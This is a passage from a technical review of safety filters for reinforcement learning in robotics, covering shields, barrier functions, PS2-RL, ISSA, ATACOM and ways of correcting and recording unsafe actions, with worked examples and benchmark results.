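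Reachability-based trajectory safeguard (RTS), which Shao, Chen, Kousik and Vasudevan published in 2021, works on this principle. It computes the region the robot could occupy while following a plan. If that region touches an obstacle, RTS looks for a safe replacement plan. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues list RTS among the methods that guarantee safety during training, assuming the equations of motion are known.

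Choosing whole plans lets the policy make fewer decisions, each with a longer effect. But the robot can make only the movements that the engineer included in the family of plans. In the wall example, it could never coast at a constant speed.

### A robot arm near a person

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) points out that RTS was developed and tested only for static obstacles. People move, and nobody has an exact model of what they will do next. Thumm and Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich, therefore assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from a machinery safety standard. They also assume that sensors measure joint positions within a known error.

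The policy controls a six-joint arm by choosing new target joint positions every 0.2 seconds, and a planner turns each target into a path. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield runs a check:

1. It takes the next short piece of the path and adds a trajectory that brings the arm to a stop along the same path.
2. It encloses each link of the arm, throughout this movement, in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends).
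3. It encloses every place the person's body could reach in that time in further capsules.
4. If no arm capsule touches a human capsule before the arm has stopped, the arm continues. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping trajectory that passed.

The braking time determines how close the arm can work to a person. At the top joint speed of 2 rad/s, braking at 10 rad/s² takes at least 0.2 seconds, in which a person's hand could move 0.4 m. The shield shortens this distance by letting the arm brake five times as hard as it accelerates in normal operation. A check takes about half a millisecond on average, well within the 4 milliseconds available.

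The theorem guarantees that the arm has stopped before a person can touch it, but a person can still walk into the stationary arm. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the requirement in this way, so that unavoidable violations caused by others do not count against the robot.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with motion-capture data of a person who walks to a table and uses a wrench. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. The shield reduced dangerous collisions from about 20% of episodes to none. The arm reached the goal in about 65% of episodes with or without the shield. With the shield, about 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stopped arm, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

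In the second experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes later. It never learned to reach the goal. The shielded arm had no dangerous collisions and learned to move around the person. All tests used one motion recording, with random changes to its starting time and position, so they cover little of what people might do. The proof covers any human movement below the speed limit, but it assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff cite a separate method that accounts for tracking errors.

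*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) extends the shield to any robot that can always reach a state in which it remains safe. To address the abrupt braking that the shield can cause, the method simulates the whole action followed by a stop, rather than only the first part of the action, before the robot starts. If this longer check fails, the method searches for a better action in advance. The original shield keeps running and provides the safety guarantee.

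### When contact is allowed

Stopping before every possible touch makes close cooperation difficult. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, let the arm touch a person when it is moving too slowly to injure them. The speed limit depends on whether the arm could trap a body part. In experiments they cite, serious skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move away than when it was clamped.

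Their system, SARA shield, examines every arm link, body part and short time interval in the planned movement. It accepts the movement only if one of these conditions holds each time:

- The link cannot reach the body part.
- The link can reach it but cannot clamp it, and the link's kinetic energy is below the limit for free contact.
- The link might clamp it, but its kinetic energy is below the much lower limit for clamping.

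If even one interval fails, the arm follows the last stopping trajectory that passed.

The shield uses geometry to rule out clamping. A hand cannot get trapped between the arm and a table if the hand cannot reach the table, if the gap is wider than the hand, or if every point on the arm's link is moving away from the table. The last test must cover the whole link, because one end can swing toward the table while the nearest point moves away. Body sizes come from the 95th percentile of a German standard, so someone must tell the system when an unusually large person is nearby.

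In Thumm and colleagues' experiments, the arm's energy during contact stayed below the injury limits, and the arm performed significantly better than with earlier safety methods. They also argue against the industrial robot standard's simpler rule that any contact below 0.25 m/s is safe. Heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed, and the rule allows only blunt shapes.

The guarantee needs more assumptions than the one for avoiding contact. The person must not actively move into a harmful contact, and the system needs a model of every surface that could trap someone. The energy limits address the first half-second of contact, so a separate controller has to release a trapped hand. The assumed top speed of a human body part is also lower, at 1.6 m/s compared with 2 m/s in the earlier study, although both figures come from the same standard. The lower figure would cut the distance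 a hand could move during a 0.2-second stop from 0.4 m to 0.32 m. The theorem does not cover a hand that moves faster than the assumed speed.

### Turning a fallback into a barrier function

A shield that switches between two policies can make a robot alternate between driving and hard braking. Backup control barrier functions use the same simulated fallback but correct the action more gradually. At each state x, the filter simulates the backup policy for T seconds and computes

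h(x) = the smaller of (the smallest safety margin during the simulation) and (the margin by which the robot is inside the final safe set at its end).

The states with h ≥ 0 are those from which the backup succeeds. They form a control-invariant set, which researchers call implicit because nobody has to write it down. Each moment of the simulated recovery adds a constraint on the current action that limits how fast the margin at that moment may shrink. As with an explicit barrier function, a small optimisation then finds the permitted action closest to the policy's.

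In the wall example, suppose the backup is full braking and T is long enough for the robot to stop. The smallest margin during the simulation is the spare distance, d − v²/4. The strictest constraint comes from the moment the robot stops and is u ≤ −2 + 2αh/v, the same limit the explicit barrier function gave. The filter gets this limit from a simulation, so the method also works when no formula exists.

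The remaining difficulty is finding a good backup policy. Engineers can design simple backup controllers by hand, but these often recover the robot from only a small part of the safe states. Kim and colleagues found that a backup barrier filter left the main policy in control for only 28.8% of the steps in the hallway, less than either switching method did.

### PS2-RL: learning the recovery

PS2-RL, a method by Yun and colleagues, learns the backup policy by reinforcement learning. It starts with a small base set of states around an equilibrium, such as driving straight along the middle of a lane at 5 m/s. Inside this set, a linear controller keeps the robot near the equilibrium. The engineer has to prove that the robot never leaves the set under this controller. This is much easier than certifying all safe states, because the robot behaves almost linearly so close to equilibrium.

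When the robot is outside the base set, a neural network steers it toward that set. In training, this recovery policy scores βᴺ, where β is between 0 and 1, if the robot reaches the base set safely in N steps, and 0 if the robot breaks a limit first. With β = 0.99, an arrival after 10 steps scores 0.90 and one after 50 steps scores 0.61. The policy therefore learns to recover safely and quickly.

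Nobody has to verify this network. If it accelerates instead of braking in some state near the wall, the simulated recovery fails, so that state is not in the implicit set and the constraints keep the robot out of it. Better training enlarges the set, but the robot stays safe even if the network is badly trained.

In the second phase, Yun and colleagues fix the backup policy and train another policy for the task. A final layer moves each of its actions to the nearest one that satisfies the backup barrier constraints. Two theorems describe the result:

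- **Safety.** If the robot starts in the implicit set, it respects its safety and actuator limits at every time step, whatever the task policy is.
- **Approximation.** A sufficiently flexible network followed by this layer can come arbitrarily close to any continuous policy that satisfies the backup constraints.

The second theorem shows that the layer does not limit what the network can learn within the certified policies. But the theorem does not cover safe policies that the backup fails to certify, and the best policy for the task could be one of them. The safety theorem assumes that the program enforces the constraints exactly, but in practice the program checks only a finite number of moments in each simulated recovery. Safety between control steps requires a high enough control rate and smooth enough dynamics.

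Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks in which the reference path leaves the safe area by design. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables must stay within 1.8 m of the lane's centre while following a path that swings 2.5 m to each side. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables must stay under a 3 m ceiling while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m. They trained each method with 10 random seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes.

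The table compares PS2-RL with three kinds of method. The first is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with either a low penalty, a high penalty or a Lagrange multiplier. The second is CPO, the constrained method described earlier, and the third is CBF-RL, which uses an explicit barrier function. The errors are root-mean-square distances from the reference path, measured sideways for the vehicle and in three dimensions for the quadrotor.

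| Method | Vehicle error (m) | Vehicle episodes without violation | Quadrotor error (m) | Quadrotor episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 | 100% | 1.14 | 99.9% |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 0.52 | 30.0% | 1.94 | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 | 64.2% | 10.62 | 70.0% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 | 97.8% | 1.99 | 100% |
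| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 | 100% |

PS2-RL with a learned backup had the smallest error of the methods without violations. On the vehicle task, two unsafe methods followed the path about as closely, but only by often leaving the lane. A high penalty also worked surprisingly well, with no violations on the vehicle task and a worst violation of 4 mm with the quadrotor. But it offers no guarantee, and its errors were about twice PS2-RL's.

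Model predictive shielding has a safety theorem, but in tests by Yun and colleagues it broke the limits in 2.2% of vehicle episodes, by up to 0.67 m. Their implementation held actions constant between control steps, and a theorem about an algorithm does not guarantee that a particular implementation is safe. CBF-RL was safe but followed the path poorly. On the quadrotor, its barrier condition could use only thrust, not rotation, to stay below the ceiling.

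The learned backup accounts for much of the improvement. It could recover the quadrotor from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup. Near the ceiling, the learned backup could recover it from 69.3% of states and the hand-designed backup from 35.5%. For the vehicle, Yun and colleagues also computed the largest possible safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. With a longer recovery time, the learned backup covered 98% of this set in the cross-section they examined.

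Without the final layer, the trained quadrotor policy broke the limit in every episode, so the policy itself had not learned to be safe. With the layer, each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two side walls to the ceiling increased the number of constraints from 110 to 312 but raised the decision time only to 0.82 milliseconds, and the quadrotor again had no violations. The computation needed to simulate the recovery grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, so it scales much better than a grid.

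PS2-RL requires known, deterministic dynamics, given as equations or a differentiable simulator. Yun and colleagues have not tested it on hardware, and they leave uncertain dynamics and limits that depend on camera images to future work. The 100% safety rates therefore show that the program behaves as the theorem predicts when the model is accurate. On a real quadrotor, a gust of wind or a heavier battery could make the recovery differ from the simulated one, and the theorem has no disturbance bound to cover the difference.

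## Correcting unsafe actions: replacement, projection and masking

A safety filter that rejects an action must still send the motors a command. Krasowski and colleagues group the options by what happens to the policy's action. Replacement discards an unsafe action and executes a verified one, which may be very different. Projection executes the verified action closest to the one the policy proposed. Masking prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action.

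### Three corrections of the same action

Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, and the policy proposes u = 1. As calculated earlier, the spare distance h is 0.5 m, and the barrier condition with α = 1 per second requires u ≤ −1.5. The safe range is therefore −2 to −1.5, which excludes the proposed action.

Replacement uses the rule

u = u_policy if the filter can verify u_policy, and u = ψ(x) otherwise,

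where ψ returns a verified action for the state x. If ψ is the fallback controller, the robot brakes fully, at −2 m/s². The function ψ can also pick a random action from the safe range, which here gives −1.75 on average. That requires knowing the whole range, while a fallback controller has to supply only one action. Krasowski and colleagues note that a fallback may be the only feasible choice when there is too little time to compute the range.

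Projection solves the problem

minimise |u − u_policy| over all verified actions u.

The closest safe action to 1 is −1.5, so the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s².

For continuous actions, masking can rescale the full range of actions to fit the safe range:

u = s_min + (u_policy − u_min)(s_max − s_min)/(u_max − u_min).

Here u_min and u_max are the limits of the full range, −2 and 2, and s_min and s_max are those of the safe range. The result is −2 + 3 × 0.5/4 = −1.625. Krasowski and colleagues, who proposed this formula, require the two ranges to have the same centre. The formula works for any interval, but their restriction would rule it out here, because no range centred on zero fits between −2 and −1.5.

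Rescaling also changes proposals that were already safe, as the table shows.

| Correction | Executed when the policy proposes 1 | Executed when the policy proposes −1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with full braking | −2 | −1.8 |
| Projection | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Masking by rescaling | −1.625 | −1.975 |

The choice affects how the robot moves over several steps. Suppose the policy keeps proposing 1 and the filter checks it every 0.1 seconds. With replacement, the robot brakes fully for 0.9 seconds, slowing to 0.2 m/s about half a metre from the wall, and then accelerates again. With projection, it brakes at about 1.5 m/s² for most of the first second and then eases off as it approaches the wall.

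Projection also preserves more of the policy's proposed action when that action has several parts. If the robot can also accelerate sideways and the policy proposes 1 forward and 0.5 to the left, projection changes only the forward part. A fallback that brakes would discard the sideways part too.

Some robots choose from a short list of actions instead of a continuous range. Projection may then be impossible, because there is no obvious distance between "open the gripper" and "turn left". Masking is simple, because the program only has to set the probability of every unverified action to zero and scale up the others so that they add up to 1. If the only verified actions have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, these become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. But the filter must check every action before the policy chooses, and if it can verify only one or two, the policy has little to learn from.

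### How early the robot must yield

The fallback check in the previous section accepted u = 1 in this state because the robot would still have had room to stop after one more step. The barrier condition rejects u = 1, even though the action is safe, because the condition limits how fast the spare distance may shrink. The fallback check requires only that some spare distance remain.

The parameter α sets how strict the barrier condition is. At 2 m/s, the condition allows u = 1 only if the spare distance is at least 3/α metres. The filter therefore starts to correct this action 4 m from the wall with α = 1, and 1.5 m from the wall with α = 6. The smaller α is, the more often the filter overrides harmless actions.

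### Projection as a quadratic program

Projection is easiest when the dynamics are control-affine, meaning that the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

rate of change of x = f(x) + G(x)u.

The rate of change of h is then also linear in u, so the barrier condition has the form g·u ≤ b, where g and b depend only on the current state. The allowed actions lie on one side of a flat boundary. The filter's problem becomes

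minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to g·u ≤ b and the actuator limits.

This is a quadratic program, a squared distance to minimise under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it quickly. With one constraint and no actuator limits, a formula gives the answer directly:

u = u_policy − max(0, (g·u_policy − b)/|g|²) g.

In the wall example, g = v/2 = 1 and b = αh − v = −1.5. The formula subtracts 2.5 from the proposed action of 1, which gives −1.5, as before.

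Other dynamics can bend the boundary of the safe set or split the set into separate pieces. If the engineer has only a simulator, the boundary has no formula, and the program has to search for it.

The quadratic program can also have no solution. One cause is a state outside the certified set. At 0.8 m from the wall and 2 m/s, for example, the barrier condition requires u ≤ −2.2, which is harder braking than the robot can deliver. A second cause is a candidate barrier function that nobody has checked against the actuator limits. The third is a conflict between constraints that can each be satisfied alone. If the wall requires u ≤ −1.5 and a vehicle close behind requires u ≥ −1, no action satisfies both, even though each constraint may come from a valid barrier function.

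When the filter's optimization problem has no solution, something else must choose the action. A predictive safety filter can carry out the rest of its last valid plan, but a barrier-function filter has no stored plan, so the engineer has to add a fallback controller. Many implementations instead let the solver violate the constraint for a large penalty. This always produces an action, but the safety proof does not cover actions that violate the constraint. A fallback controller also lacks a guarantee unless a separate proof covers the states in which it takes over.

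### RL-CBF: a known model and a learned correction

RL-CBF, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2019, is one of the main projection systems for reinforcement learning. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe its model as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + g(xₜ)uₜ + d(xₜ),

where f and g are known and d is the part of the motion that the engineer's equations leave out. A Gaussian process estimates d from recorded motion. At each step, a quadratic program finds the action closest to the policy's that satisfies a discrete barrier condition for the predicted next state. New data from training then improve the estimate of d.

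The guarantee holds only if the control-affine model and the Gaussian process's error bounds are correct. If the bounds are too narrow, the program may compute an action that satisfies its constraints but is unsafe on the real robot. Engineers rarely know enough about the unknown function to prove that the bounds are correct.

The barrier function must allow for the same errors as the constraint. Suppose that, according to the Gaussian process, the real deceleration could be 0.2 m/s² weaker than commanded. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s, the limit on the action then tightens from −1.5 to −1.7 m/s². The function h = d − v²/4, where d is again the distance, is based on full-strength brakes. If the engineer still uses it, the program has no solution at 2 m/s once the spare distance falls below 0.2 m. The engineer needs a barrier function for the weaker brakes, such as d − v²/3.6.

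Reviewers disagree about how to classify RL-CBF. Zhao and colleagues list it among methods that aim for safety after convergence, while Krasowski and colleagues count it as provably safe reinforcement learning. Krasowski and colleagues say they include some methods with unbounded disturbances if these would be provably safe with bounded ones. A Gaussian process with normally distributed noise gives only a probabilistic safety guarantee, so calling RL-CBF provably safe seems to require an extra assumption.

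### The implicit safe set algorithm: queries to a simulator

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ISSA, an algorithm with an offline part and an online part. ISSA needs a function that returns the next state for a given state and action, such as an accurate simulator of the robot, but it doesn't need equations of motion.

The safety index φ introduced earlier is at most 0 in safe states. The engineer chooses its parameters offline: the margin c, the exponent n of the distance and the weight k of the approach speed. A design rule uses only the robot's limits to give values for which a safe action always exists. For n = 1 in continuous time, k must be at least the top relative speed divided by the strongest deceleration. If the robot in the wall example has a top speed of 2 m/s, k = 1 is enough, and the safe states are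 those with d ≥ v, ignoring the small margin c. If its top speed is 4 m/s, k must be at least 2, so the robot has to stay at least 4 m from the wall when moving at 2 m/s, although it could stop in 1 m.

Online, an action is acceptable if the simulator predicts that

φ(next state) ≤ max(φ(current state) − η, 0),

where η sets how fast the index must fall if it is above zero. When the policy's action fails this test, ISSA searches for the boundary of the safe actions:

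1. It picks several random directions from the unsafe action and moves along each in steps that double in size.
2. If it reaches a safe action, it repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the safe one to locate the boundary. It drops directions that leave the actuator limits.
3. It executes the boundary action closest to the policy's.
4. If no direction reaches a safe action, it tries a grid of actions, and refines the grid until it finds a safe one from which to search.

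Suppose the safe range is again −2 to −1.5 and the policy proposes 1. With a starting step of 0.4 in the braking direction, the search tries 0.6, −0.2 and −1.8, which is safe. Repeatedly halving the interval then gives −1, −1.4, −1.6 and finally −1.5. With a starting step of 0.5, the search would jump from −0.5 to −2.5, beyond the brakes' limit, and miss the safe range, which is the kind of case the grid covers.

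The theorem for discrete time states that a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it, and that a robot that starts outside reaches it in finite time. The second part needs an extra rule that prevents the robot from circling an obstacle at a constant distance forever. The main assumptions are as follows:

- The robot and the obstacles are circles on a plane, and the robot moves exactly as the simulator predicts.
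- Relative speed, acceleration and turning rate have known limits, and some action produces every combination of acceleration and turning rate within those limits.
- The time step is short enough, and acceleration and turning rate stay constant during it.
- At most one obstacle at a time is close enough to be critical.

Zhao and colleagues call these assumptions easy to meet in practice. That seems optimistic for the last assumption, since two people approaching a robot from opposite sides would violate it. The theorem also does not include a bound on disturbances, so an accurate simulator is not quite enough to guarantee safety.

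The time step matters even when the model is perfect. In a small test with 0.01-second steps, a filter that solved the continuous-time problem let the safety index jump to a large positive value, while the discrete-time version brought it steadily below zero.

Zhao and colleagues combined ISSA with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested the combination on eight Safety Gym tasks with five random seeds each. A simulated robot had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding one or four hazards or pillars. ISSA had no violations in any task, during or after training. CPO and the Lagrangian method had violations in all eight, although their cost limit was zero. On average, ISSA received about 95% as much reward as the other safe methods, but its reward was 27% below that of unfiltered PPO on the hardest pushing task.

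These tests set η = 0, as in the continuous-time theorem, but the simulator advances in finite time steps. The tests are good evidence that the method works, though they do not quite meet the conditions of either theorem. The filter also queried the same simulator in which the robot moved, so its predictions were exact.

Simulation accounted for almost all of ISSA's computing time. Using 3 search directions instead of 10 reduced the filter's running time by about 70%, but it also reduced the return by 26%, probably because the corrected actions were further from the policy's original actions. A larger k made it easier to find a safe action but reduced the return. The best k is therefore the smallest one for which every state has a safe action.

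*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) replaces the simulator with a Gaussian process trained on recorded data. Its theorem guarantees that a robot in a safe state is still safe at the next step with probability 1 − δ. The guarantee covers only one step, so the risk adds up over a run. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that the training data must also cover a grid of states. A grid with ten values for each of six state variables has a million points.

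### The linear safety layer

Dalal and colleagues proposed a simpler projection in 2018. A neural network learns from recorded data how each part of the action affects a safety cost, under the model

c(next state) ≈ c(current state) + g(x)·u.

The cost must stay below a limit. Because the model is linear in u, the formula for a single constraint gives the corrected action without a solver or a simulator.

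The linear model is inaccurate for nonlinear robots, and the safe set algorithm's developers at Carnegie Mellon point out another problem: the user specifies the cost directly, so some states may have no safe action. For example, suppose the cost depends only on the distance to the wall. A robot 0.15 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s needs u ≤ −10 to avoid reaching it within the next 0.1 seconds, which is five times what the brakes can deliver.

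The formula also has no term for motion that continues without any action. If the robot coasts toward the wall at 2 m/s with u = 0, the model predicts no change in its distance, although the robot is 0.2 m closer after one step. The model therefore suits robots whose actions set their speed better than those whose actions set their acceleration.

Zhao and colleagues found that the linear layer did little to prevent violations in the eight Safety Gym tasks. In five of them, its average cost over all of training was higher than unfiltered PPO's. Dalal's method remains attractive because it needs little computation, but its guarantee holds only if the learned linear model is correct and a safe action exists.

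### ATACOM: acting along the constraints

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) presents ATACOM, a method that gives the policy a new set of actions, all of them safe. It is similar to masking in this way, but the safe actions do not have to form a box.

The method writes each limit as k(x) ≤ 0 and adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0, so that

k(x) + μ = 0.

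For the wall, k = −d, so the slack is the distance d. The pairs of states and slacks that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The robot stays safe as long as it moves along this surface. At any given point, the directions along the surface form the tangent space. The policy's action selects one of these directions, and a matrix calculation converts that direction into a motor command.

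To keep μ from reaching zero, ATACOM makes the slack change more slowly as it shrinks. Suppose that the robot's action sets its speed directly, and that the slack changes at a rate proportional to its size, with a factor of 1. A command of 1 m/s toward the wall then produces a speed of

d/√(1 + d²).

This is 0.89 m/s at a distance of 2 m, 0.45 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.10 m/s at 0.1 m. The robot slows down without a solver and without a sudden switch between the policy and a filter. A larger factor distorts the policy's actions less but requires a faster control loop.

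The full controller also cancels the effect of the robot's own dynamics or a moving obstacle when either would bring the robot closer to the limit, and it pulls the robot back if it has already crossed the limit. For a robot controlled through acceleration, the engineer must first combine distance and speed into one constraint, as with high-order barrier functions.

The safety theorem requires known control-affine dynamics, smooth constraints and no more constraints at their limits than the robot has independent actions. It also requires an admissible action at every state in the region it covers, so it does not cover states where the robot's brakes are too weak to keep it safe. With bounded disturbances, Liu and colleagues prove only that constraint violations stay bounded.

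Liu and colleagues ran tests with ten moving obstacles, which followed fixed paths at up to the robot's top speed. The robot knew the obstacles' velocities exactly but reached its target without a collision in only 90% of 1,000 runs. They attribute the failures to situations in which several constraints were active and no action could satisfy them all. When the robot treated the obstacles as stationary, the success rate fell to 34%.

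### Air hockey on a physical robot

Air hockey is a harder test, because a robot arm has to hit a puck fast without striking the table. Liu and colleagues used a seven-joint KUKA arm with 21 constraints on its joints, its height above the table and its distance from the edges. In simulation, with a correct model of the arm's top speed, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation. They attribute the violations mainly to the control rate of 50 commands per second and to errors in following the commands. Overestimating the arm's top speed generally led to more violations, because the controller then relied on motions that the arm could not perform.

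*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extended ATACOM to mobile robots, manipulators and tasks near people, using learned distance functions for complicated shapes. Before the air hockey study, work with ATACOM had run only policies that had finished training on physical robots. In that study, Liu and colleagues let the policy keep learning on the robot itself.

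The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but in only 12% on the physical table, where the puck and the arm moved differently. After 3,000 practice shots over about 24 hours, it scored in 71%. A conventional planner scored in 30%, although it hit the puck harder. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero. This is one of the stronger demonstrations of learning on hardware, but the theorem still leads one to expect small violations when the model is imperfect.

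Near a limit, ATACOM slows motion away from the limit as much as motion toward it. At 0.1 m from the wall, a command to back away at 1 m/s produces only 0.10 m/s, so the robot tends to linger where it is least safe. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct this by calculating whether an action would move the robot toward each limit and ignoring the limits it would move away from. The robot could then back away at almost full speed.

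In simulated air hockey and quadrotor tasks with 15 random seeds, this change sped up learning and generally improved final performance. Violations stayed close to zero, though they were sometimes higher early in training, when the robot moved more freely. Magliano and colleagues argue that the original safety guarantee still holds if the model and constraints are perfect. They have not yet tested the change on hardware.

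### Filters with a learned safety critic

A filter can also use a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation later. It needs no model of the dynamics, and the robot's own experience supplies the training data. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes several ways to correct an action with such a network:

- Conservative safety critics train the network to overestimate the danger. If an action's estimated risk is above a threshold, the program draws new actions from the policy until one passes.
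- Recovery RL trains both a critic and a recovery policy on recorded data before the task begins. When the critic rates an action as unsafe, the recovery policy takes over.
- The unrolling safety layer changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the predicted cost, until the prediction is within the limit.

Recovery RL and the unrolling safety layer have the same architecture as a provably safe system. Recovery RL uses replacement, and the unrolling safety layer uses a form of projection. But they lack a proof that the filter never accepts an unsafe action, and the induction argument for provable safety depends on that proof.

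In the earlier example, a robot 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s could no longer stop in time after one step at u = 1. If the filter accepts actions with an estimated risk of up to 5% and the critic estimates the risk of this action at 3%, the robot accelerates, and no recovery policy can then prevent the collision.

Training the critic to be pessimistic makes such mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out in states unlike those in the data. The critic also needs examples of failure or near-failure to learn what to avoid, and on a physical robot someone has to collect them. Conservative safety critics build on CPO and inherit its bound on expected cost, but that bound limits only the average cost and was very loose in the earlier example.

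A learned critic can still be the practical choice for a robot too complex for a certified filter. Zhao and colleagues report that the unrolling safety layer reached zero violations after convergence on several difficult benchmarks. An engineer can also freeze the policy and its filter and test them together on new episodes, as Kushwaha and Biron did. This gives a statistical guarantee for the whole system without any proof about the critic.

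## Training a policy behind a safety filter

A safety filter protects the robot whatever action the policy proposes, but it also changes the data the policy learns from. The robot may execute a different action from the one the policy outputs, and the reward and next state depend on the executed action.

Engineers could avoid this complication by training in simulation without a filter and adding one afterwards, but Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy may come to rely on unsafe actions. When the filter blocks those actions, the policy can fail because it has learned no alternative. Yun and colleagues found that filtering only after training made their robots follow the reference path less closely.

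### Different proposals, the same result

Suppose again that the robot is 1.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and that the barrier condition allows accelerations between −2 and −1.5 m/s². If the policy proposes 1, 0 or −1, projection changes it to −1.5. The robot reaches the same next state and receives the same reward in all three cases, so the data give no reason to prefer one proposal to another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

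Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows from an action in a given state, then shift the policy's action in the direction that raises this estimate. Here an accurate critic gives every proposal above −1.5 the same value, so the estimate gives no direction in which to shift those proposals. This is harmless if −1.5 is the best safe action, because the robot already executes it. But if −1.8 would be better and the policy proposes 1, training can reveal this only when random exploration happens to produce a proposal inside the safe range.

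When an action has several components, projection removes only some of the differences between unsafe proposals. In the earlier example with sideways acceleration, the policy can still learn which sideways acceleration works best. But at a corner of the safe set, where two limits meet, projection can send a wedge of proposals to a single point, so the policy can't learn from differences in either direction. With replacement, the policy can't distinguish between any of the unsafe proposals in a state.

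Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one also has an advantage, because the robot tries actions from the whole safe range. With projection, it keeps executing actions on the edge of that range. Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often left few safe actions at the next step, so a series of unsafe proposals could quickly leave the robot with almost none.

### What the algorithm records

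The engineer has to decide which action to store with each observed reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

- **The proposed action.** The algorithm treats the filter as part of the robot's surroundings.
- **The proposed action with a penalty.** The algorithm also subtracts something from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.
- **The executed action.** The record describes what the robot did, but the action did not come from the policy.
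- **Both.** After an intervention, the algorithm stores the executed action and, separately, the proposed action with a penalty.

Recording the executed action may seem the most accurate choice, but it can mislead an on-policy algorithm, which assumes that its data come from the current policy. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. A basic policy-gradient update moves the mean in proportion to

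(recorded action − mean) / variance,

multiplied by how much better than expected the outcome was. A proposal of 1.2 gives a factor of 0.8. If the algorithm records the executed action of −1.5 instead, the factor is −10. A single record then has more than twelve times as much influence, and a disappointing outcome pushes the mean away from −1.5, further into the unsafe range.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they should cope better with this record.

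### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of correction on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. Random disturbances within a known bound acted on the quadrotor. The researchers trained policies with TD3, SAC, DQN, and both continuous-action and discrete-action versions of PPO. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 training steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All the filters used the same control-invariant set, computed in advance.

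No filtered run violated a safety limit, as the theory predicts. Without a filter, the quadrotor policies from TD3, SAC and continuous PPO still had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training.

Replacement with a random safe action gave the highest average reward and needed far fewer interventions than projection or masking. On the quadrotor, the trained policies did better with replacement than with projection for every algorithm except continuous PPO, one of the five tested. With TD3, masking did slightly better than both. The average ranking is a reasonable starting point for choosing a filter, but it does not hold for every algorithm.

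For some algorithms, the choice of record mattered more than the choice of filter. The table shows the quadrotor results with random replacement. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the intervention rate is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

| Record | Discrete PPO: reward | Discrete PPO: interventions | TD3: reward | TD3: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.13 | 2% | −0.19 | 12% |
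| Proposed action with penalty | −0.11 | 0% | −0.21 | 13% |
| Executed action | −0.42 | 82% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Both | −0.38 | 32% | −0.21 | 6% |

Recording the executed action ruined training for PPO, which is on-policy, but had almost no effect on TD3, which is off-policy. Averaged over all five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and beat the average of the unfiltered algorithms. With projection and discrete PPO, for example, the penalty cut the intervention rate from 46% to 2%.

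Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only when the algorithm is off-policy. Replacing unsafe actions with those of a fallback controller and adding a penalty was among the best combinations and simple to build. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter, because small numerical errors often left its optimisation problem without a solution.

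Both tasks reward the robot for staying near a safe equilibrium, so good behaviour and safe behaviour are largely the same. A penalty for approaching the limits therefore reduces task performance only slightly. It could reduce performance more in a task where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set.

### Correcting the learning rule

Projection can also make the learned policy worse than the best safe one, even when the critic is accurate. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show this for Q-learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. Q-learning learns the value Q(x, u) of each action u in state x, then picks the action with the highest value.

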